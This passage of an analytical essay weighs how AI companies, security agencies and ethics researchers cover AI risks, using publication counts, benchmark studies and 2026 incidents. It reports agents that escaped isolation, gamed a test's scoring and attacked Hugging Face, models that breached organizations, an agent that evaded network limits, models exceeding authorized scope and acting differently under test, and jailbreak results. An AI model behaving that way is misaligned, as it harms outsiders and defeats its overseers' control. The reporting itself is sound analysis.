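The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment and with testing and evaluation, mostly on models that had not yet reached customers. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, and found any of them in only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. They write that research on ethics and bias in generative AI now gets attention only from academics.

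The 4 percent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The eight areas differ a lot. The next table shows the counts divided by each group's total output, which was 1,527 papers for the companies and 3,578 for the universities after the adjustment for authorship.

| Area | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
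|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behavior (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |

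Relative to their output, companies wrote twice as much as universities about accuracy and about a third as much about misinformation. This roughly fits the commercial argument. A wrong answer annoys the customer who gets it, while a customer who uses a model to write propaganda gets what they want and the harm falls on others. Medicine fits less well, because hospitals would surely complain about a dangerous product. The counts are small enough that a dozen misclassified papers would change these results.

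Some papers probably are misplaced. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues list the search terms "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so they would have missed a paper on chatbots that give patients the wrong dose unless it also used one of those terms. The finance search was too broad. It returned any paper that mentioned finance, and only 18 percent of those counted as safety research. So the 4 and 6 percent figures are rough, and probably too low for the areas with the shortest lists of search terms.

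Strauss and colleagues' selection of safety papers has weaknesses too. They first dropped every paper without a word such as "control", "evaluation" or "trust", which removed about half. An OpenAI model then identified which of the rest were about safety, and a model also sorted those into eight categories. They name different models for this work in different places and report no human check. Because each paper went into a single category, several on flattery and persuasion ended up under alignment. Company research on bias could have ended up there too, since companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of the model's personality, to settle before release. The charts also leave out any category with fewer than ten papers, so companies may publish a little on topics that seem to be covered by "only academics".

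Publications are an imperfect measure of the work companies do. Only four papers in the collection deal with content moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely in their products. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. Fixes that a company keeps to itself still protect its own customers, but they do much less for people who use another developer's model, and nobody outside the company can check them.

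A newer count with better checks supports the finding about deployment. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. One family of language models labeled the papers, a model from a different family relabeled samples of them, and a person settled the disagreements, siding with the original labels in 96 of 131 cases. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 0.8 percent drew on evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent audited a deployed system.

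Silva didn't separate companies from universities, so we can't tell from her figures who is responsible for the gap. Strauss and colleagues found that only about 15 to 35 percent of testing papers dealt seriously with AI in use, with little difference between companies and universities. They blame access to data. Companies hold the logs of what their products do and have legal and commercial reasons not to publish them. University researchers would like to study the logs but can't get them, so they can't fill the gap on their own.

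Silva's totals fit Krueger's claim. The several hundred technical researchers in McAleese's count also write a good deal that never goes to a conference, so they probably didn't write most of 1,282 conference papers in one year. The topics also fit the claim. Interpretability, attacks on models to find weaknesses, and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers, and companies have uses for all of them. Scheming and deception, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together accounted for 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent. The imbalance is striking, although the count understates work on these last topics because labs and nonprofits publish much of it on their own websites.

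*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked for gaps in the companies' safety research. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by safety approach, and considered companies' incentives to pursue each one. It singled out as gaps model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it), safety by design (systems built so that one can prove how they will behave) and multi-agent safety (risks that arise when AI systems interact). Silva's count suggests that the wider field didn't fill these gaps either. Of her 2,182 safety papers, 3 were mainly about model organisms and 19 about multi-agent safety.

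### Safety gains that come with capability

Companies improve some safety properties simply by making models more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured which ones in *Safetywashing*, whose title means presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in scores, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, and they treated anything below 0.40 as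 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
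| Deciding without regard to race, sex or age | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not assuming stereotypes in ambiguous cases | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should leave the properties these benchmarks measure to scaling and work on problems that will persist or get worse in bigger models. For the top rows of the table, this is a good reason to discount futures where alignment is easy, since a company improves these scores whenever it builds a better product.

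The result for preferred answers can also be read less favorably, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people or AI judges like the answers. Wentworth complained that training on approval teaches models to look good, and these two scores would rise whether companies were solving alignment problems or hiding them.

Flattery is the closest example in these data to the kind of problem Wentworth described. Strauss and colleagues cite experiments in which both people and the models that predict human ratings sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer. The customer is pleased, so the company gets no complaint. Flattery was also worse in the more capable models that Ren and colleagues tested. But researchers have noticed it, so it is more like the echo chamber, which other people can see, than the fully invisible problems that worried Wentworth most.

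How researchers measure a property can also determine whether it seems to improve on its own. When a well-calibrated model claims to be 70 percent sure, it is right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as answers become more accurate. A company could therefore report a better Brier score for a model that was no better at judging its own uncertainty.

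Buyers have even more trouble comparing AI agents, which act on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of 18 models on a benchmark of harmful tasks but the second worst at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. If buyers can't tell which agent is safer, they can't reward the company that makes it.

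Wang and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable models did better at customer service tasks in a shop (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). A customer who chose the model that was best at the job would tend to get one that behaved worse in those scenarios. But correlations based on about 20 models can vanish when more are tested. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 with seven models and almost none with 18.

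A funder should therefore vary the discount by problem, even if alignment is easy. Company work is nearly as relevant as safety research to making models follow ordinary instructions, so extra safety effort there adds little. But more product development may do nothing about flattery or bias, or may make them worse, so for those problems the funder should count only the company staff who work on them specifically.

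### The incidents and pauses of 2026

A group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

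Commercial incentives did not prevent this because the agents were in a test, so no customer could have complained beforehand, and the victim was an outsider. The failure also involved many agents acting together, which is the subject of only 19 of the safety papers Silva counted. Anthropic had a similar problem. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

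Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

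The pauses are evidence that incentives work to some degree, because both companies gave up time in a race they are spending heavily to win. But they acted after the incidents, and the first round of fixes didn't prevent the next one. It's also unclear whether customers were the reason they paused. Federal regulators were already investigating the industry, as Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, and either company may have feared new rules more than lost sales. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals, and antitrust law may limit agreements to pause together.

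OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in support of the commercial argument. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. In internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters (2026) summarized in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Buyers would notice and resent this fault, because an agent that exceeds its permissions can damage its owner's business. OpenAI found the fault before they did and gave up the revenue from the release, at least for now.

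That outcome depended on the model misbehaving while OpenAI was testing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models are increasingly likely to recognize when they are being tested and to behave differently than they would in real use. If the model had stayed within its permissions during tests but not in real use, OpenAI would have put it on sale in October.

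## Do national security bodies cover futures dominated by misuse?

An AI agent that never exceeds its permissions can still do great harm if the person who sets the permissions wants it to. Safety researchers usually leave such people to the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services.

Buck Shlegeris thinks the word "misuse" covers two threats that need different defenses. The first, which is mostly outsider misuse, is that AI gives weak actors abilities they used to lack. The standard example is a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that seriously tried to produce biological weapons and failed. Because defenders have AI too, AI makes such a group a huge problem only where attacking is easier than defending. The second, which is mostly authorized misuse, is that AI gives people who are already powerful much more power over everyone else. A head of government could use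 it to take permanent control or to watch citizens more closely than any regime has so far, and the chief executive of an AI company could use the company's own models to do the same.

Developers can defend against outsiders by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, and guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. A chief executive can get around all of these defenses. Companies can run versions of their models without the refusal training, and their chief executives already control the weights.

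One critic thought Shlegeris went a little too far. The critic argued that if the ordinary model refuses to help with a takeover, the chief executive needs the unrestricted version, and the company can limit who uses it. Those limits would be pointless if anyone could trick the ordinary model into helping, so robust refusals make it easier to police executives too. The critic conceded that refusals are nearly useless against powerful people doing what powerful people normally do, such as gradually increasing the surveillance of dissidents. Shlegeris's own remedies include telling more people what is happening inside AI companies, so that a small group can't plot unnoticed, and treating senior staff as possible insider threats. Another participant pointed out that these remedies only constrain people who aren't officially in charge, so they wouldn't stop a government that takes over the company.

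Making AI more obedient can make the second threat worse. The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this, but expect that we will also need robust models, methods for controlling AI and, above all, good governance. If they are right, whoever polices the operators will have more to do if alignment is easy, because companies will make their systems obedient as part of their normal business.

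### Two small institutes

Britain and the United States each have a technical body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. That February, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American body into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to test for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already told outside scientists to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to *Wired*.

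The changes brought both bodies closer to outsider misuse and further from the harms that AI ethics researchers study. In September 2026, an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI's official name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Hindustan Times printed the order in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

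| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Annual budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | |
| Power to make companies cooperate | None | None |
| Publishes its assessments of models | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

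The British budget is inferred from two comparisons. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), reported that CAISI had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* added half of a two-year loan to reach about $15 million, and put British funding at almost six times that. After allowing for the loan, the two accounts agree fairly well, implying a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

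CAISI has good access to models for its size. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its protections. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

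Little of this work reaches the public. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But in June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since it may share its findings privately, but other developers and researchers can't learn from findings that aren't published.

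### Power without expertise

The American government can stop a release quickly when it wants to. This year the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of that department but had little to do with the decision. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but the decision came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff then pressed for the models' return.

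This makes it hard to score the second of the four tests for coverage, whether a field can act on what it finds. The people with authority may not consult the technical experts, who have no authority of their own. The White House also removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money.

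A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. A more ambitious draft would authorize $100 million and let CAISI license private auditors, though companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. Neither had become law when Transformer described them.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it is better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency. Its influence depends on ministers' willingness to listen, and they are currently willing. The autumn budget gave it another £120 million, according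 to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, an industry association.

### Evidence on cyberattacks and biology

In March 2026 the British institute published results from two cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for practicing attacks. One imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same computing budget. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59 percent and takes no special skill. In April the institute ran the same attack with Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts.

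Real targets are harder than these networks, which have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The second range, which imitates an industrial control system, was also much harder in the March tests, and no model got past the third of its seven steps. But the rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps in eighteen months doesn't depend on how realistic the range is, since every model faced the same one. The institute paid for the tests with public money, so the developers of the models didn't fund them.

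Reports from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also said there was evidence that attackers had used AI against the work and pensions ministry. Such counts depend on how well investigators recognize AI's part in an attack, which will probably improve as they look for it more.

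The evidence on biology is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that Active Site, a research organization, ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

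So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The trial used models from mid-2025. It is decent evidence that those models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but only limited evidence about later models or people with some training.

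Biology is the largest item in the British government's £415 million security package. A biosecurity initiative receives £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Another £70 million goes to a center for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million to the first phase of a national cyber defense system. Spending the most on biology is defensible even though the evidence of AI's contribution is weakest there, because an epidemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks and defenses against epidemics take years to build.

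### Models that anyone can download

Testing before release and blocking suspicious users work only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can run a private copy and train away its refusals. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a dangerous ability that testers find in a new closed model will be available to everyone, without safeguards, in about half a year.

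CAISI assesses foreign models, but neither institute can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The best remaining defenses, such as repairing software, detecting outbreaks early and prosecuting criminals, work whatever model the attacker uses. Security agencies do these things anyway and safety researchers mostly don't, so this is where the agencies are most relevant to outsider misuse. The US Justice Department set up a task force in October to coordinate its cases involving AI, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's targets include foreign states, transnational criminal organizations, and people and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

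Whether the agencies can do this within half a year is harder to answer. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Large organizations are often slow to repair such flaws, and defending one system can leave another exposed. In *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, Stone and Satter (2026) describe a break-in at one of the American military's biggest cloud platforms. The response to the break-in blocked updates to programs already running there, so staff couldn't install fixes just as a new batch of serious vulnerabilities became public. Nobody has established who the attackers were or whether they used AI, so the case is evidence only about the defenders.

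Delay does much less harm when AI advances slowly. Suppose an agency takes six months to respond to a new ability. If attackers' tools double in capability every four months, the tools will be 2.8 times as capable by the time the agency responds. If they double every two years, they will be only 1.2 times as capable. Security bodies may therefore cover outsider misuse well if AI advances slowly but badly if it advances quickly, even with the same staff and budget.

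### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of safety, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and by early November the administration hadn't said how it would check compliance.

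Days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Gulf News, in *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

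The charter the force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies they wouldn't tolerate late notification, but the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account.

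A reporting system would be an improvement. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. But the government will depend on companies to notice and report incidents, and it hasn't announced any penalty for failing to report them. The 120 days are also nearly as long as the shorter estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up.

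Britain relies on cooperation too. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Even the new British biosecurity initiative will use up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have so far had good reasons to accept government testing, which reassures customers and brings free expertise. Those reasons would weaken if a test threatened to delay an important product, which is when outside testing matters most.

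### The state's own use

None of these bodies has the job of stopping its own government from misusing AI. The Justice Department's task force targets foreign states, criminals and companies. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president, who would be a suspect in the most serious cases of authorized misuse. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presents AI safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy and pushes privacy and civil rights into the background.

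A dispute in early 2026 shows how little the government is set up to limit itself. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Michael, who argued publicly that Anthropic's model would "pollute" the defense supply chain, is now designing the system through which Anthropic reports its failures to the government. The limit on state use came from a supplier, which the government could replace.

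*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a check that doesn't rely on a government's good intentions. The three expect rivals to sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the world with AI, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They combine it with export controls and security measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

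Deterrence of this kind might also discourage a company chief or a president whose bid for power at home looked to rival countries like a bid for power abroad. But rivals would have to notice in time, and software progress is harder to see or bomb than a new data center. Rivals would also have little reason to intervene on behalf of another country's citizens. Some might want to buy the obedient AI that a government uses to find and jail its critics, and that use doesn't threaten the government's neighbors.

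If 100 safety researchers work on each kind of misuse, and each of 2,000 security officials does 0.2 times as much as a safety researcher on outsider misuse and 0.01 times as much on authorized misuse, then by the formula for diminishing returns, funding one more safety researcher does about four times as much good on authorized misuse as on outsider misuse. Both 0.2 and 0.01 are guesses, and the second number could be below zero, because an agency that becomes better at using AI against terrorists also becomes better at using it against anyone else.

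### Military systems that pursue the wrong goal

Security bodies might also help in worlds where alignment is hard, since armies and intelligence agencies need systems they can trust. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined this in *Off Target* (2026). The armed forces have decades of experience with unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace a fault like that through the code, but they can't trace a neural network's faults that way.

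CNAS argues that misalignment is also a different problem from unreliability. Greater capability improves an unreliable targeting system, but it makes a misaligned one better at finding the wrong targets. Testing may not reveal the difference. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. War constantly produces unfamiliar situations, and an enemy will deliberately create more. Soldiers and spies also need systems that can deceive, keep secrets and use force when authorized, which conflicts with the honesty and harmlessness that companies usually train for.

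In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon openly accepts some of this danger, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS considers the urgency appropriate but wants the government to learn to judge alignment for itself. It recommends that CAISI add alignment to its work, that agencies run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators, and that agencies buy from at least two independent developers so that a flaw in one model doesn't affect everything. It also wants federal research agencies to fund alignment research that competing companies are likely to neglect. Congress has required the Pentagon to develop standard assessments of AI models, which could include tests of alignment.

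These recommendations are a fair list of what American security bodies weren't yet doing in March. The British institute has gone further. In a letter to Burnham at the end of November, it said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also warned that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that it is highly uncertain how far this will go. Burnham read this warning to the committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduced it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

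The safety community itself funds or staffs some of this work. Coefficient Giving, the community's largest funder, paid for the CNAS paper, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is CAISI's head of AI safety. A funder who gave hard-alignment work lower priority because security bodies had taken it up would partly be counting the community's own people and grants as outside effort.

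## Do AI ethics researchers cover slow AI progress?

AI ethics researchers have spent years studying how governments use AI to watch their critics. Security agencies won't stop their own government from doing this. The researchers also look for bias in software that screens job applicants or predicts crime, and ask who should be held responsible for its mistakes. They press for transparency, so that people can find out how a system judged them. Other topics they study include facial recognition and employers' use of software to monitor or replace workers.

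These harms build up over time. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects an extra 2 percent of applicants from one ethnic group, and a million members of that group apply for jobs each year. That is 20,000 people a year, which adds up to 60,000 if a far more powerful technology replaces the software after three years, and 400,000 if employers still use it after twenty. So the field's work matters most if AI stays ordinary for decades.

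### The case for a slow world

The best-known argument that AI will change society slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published in April 2025. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

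"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI progress into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and society reorganizes around them. Each step has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't cause a sudden jump in their effects.

Safety is one of the limits. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier listed about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice or insurance. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool from the medical software company Epic shows why. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics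 for sepsis, which nobody can know before the diagnosis.

Habits and organizations also slow AI's effects. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned around it. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they told readers not to adopt their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly and AI systems learn to improve themselves, because the main obstacles lie outside the systems.

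### Weaknesses in that case

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035. But she argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that wouldn't show it resembles earlier technologies. A change could take thirty years and still be unlike anything electricity did. This seems right, so slow AI progress could still bring dangers for which the history of bias and labor disputes is a poor guide.

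Slow adoption also does little to slow an attacker. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because new dangers can emerge that even the developers didn't know about. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agreed that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse rests instead on the claim that society can make itself resilient, for instance by testing the defenses of schools and hospitals or by screening orders for synthetic biology. They compared AI with automated tools for finding software flaws, which have long outperformed unaided people and which defenders also learned to use. But they said there was a period in the early internet when teenagers could bring down major websites,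 and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

Their framework also assumes that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not while companies are developing it. The July attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. One incident doesn't refute a theory about how whole economies change, but it shows that a system can hurt outsiders before any of the slower steps have begun.

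They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction may still hold, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, but it now looks less likely to.

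Kapoor and Narayanan say it is consistent to accept their economic argument and doubt their safety argument. That is probably the best position for a funder. The economic argument has more historical support, and it matters most to AI ethics because biased hiring and workplace surveillance spread through ordinary organizations. On this view, employers could adopt AI slowly while hackers adopt it quickly.

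### How separate are the two groups?

Safety researchers can build on work about slow AI progress only if they know about it, and people learn a lot from their coauthors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together.

The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, nine of them general meetings on machine learning or language processing and three specialized in ethics or security. It searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". A language model then used the title and abstract of each match to classify whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

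Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper that scored 1 was pure safety, one that scored 0 was pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, using the author's combined papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
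|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same group. They also found that 88.1 percent of the shortest coauthor chains between safety and ethics researchers passed through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. Their abstract says 5 percent of papers, but the results are for authors. They conclude that the two fields would lose touch without the few people who connect them.

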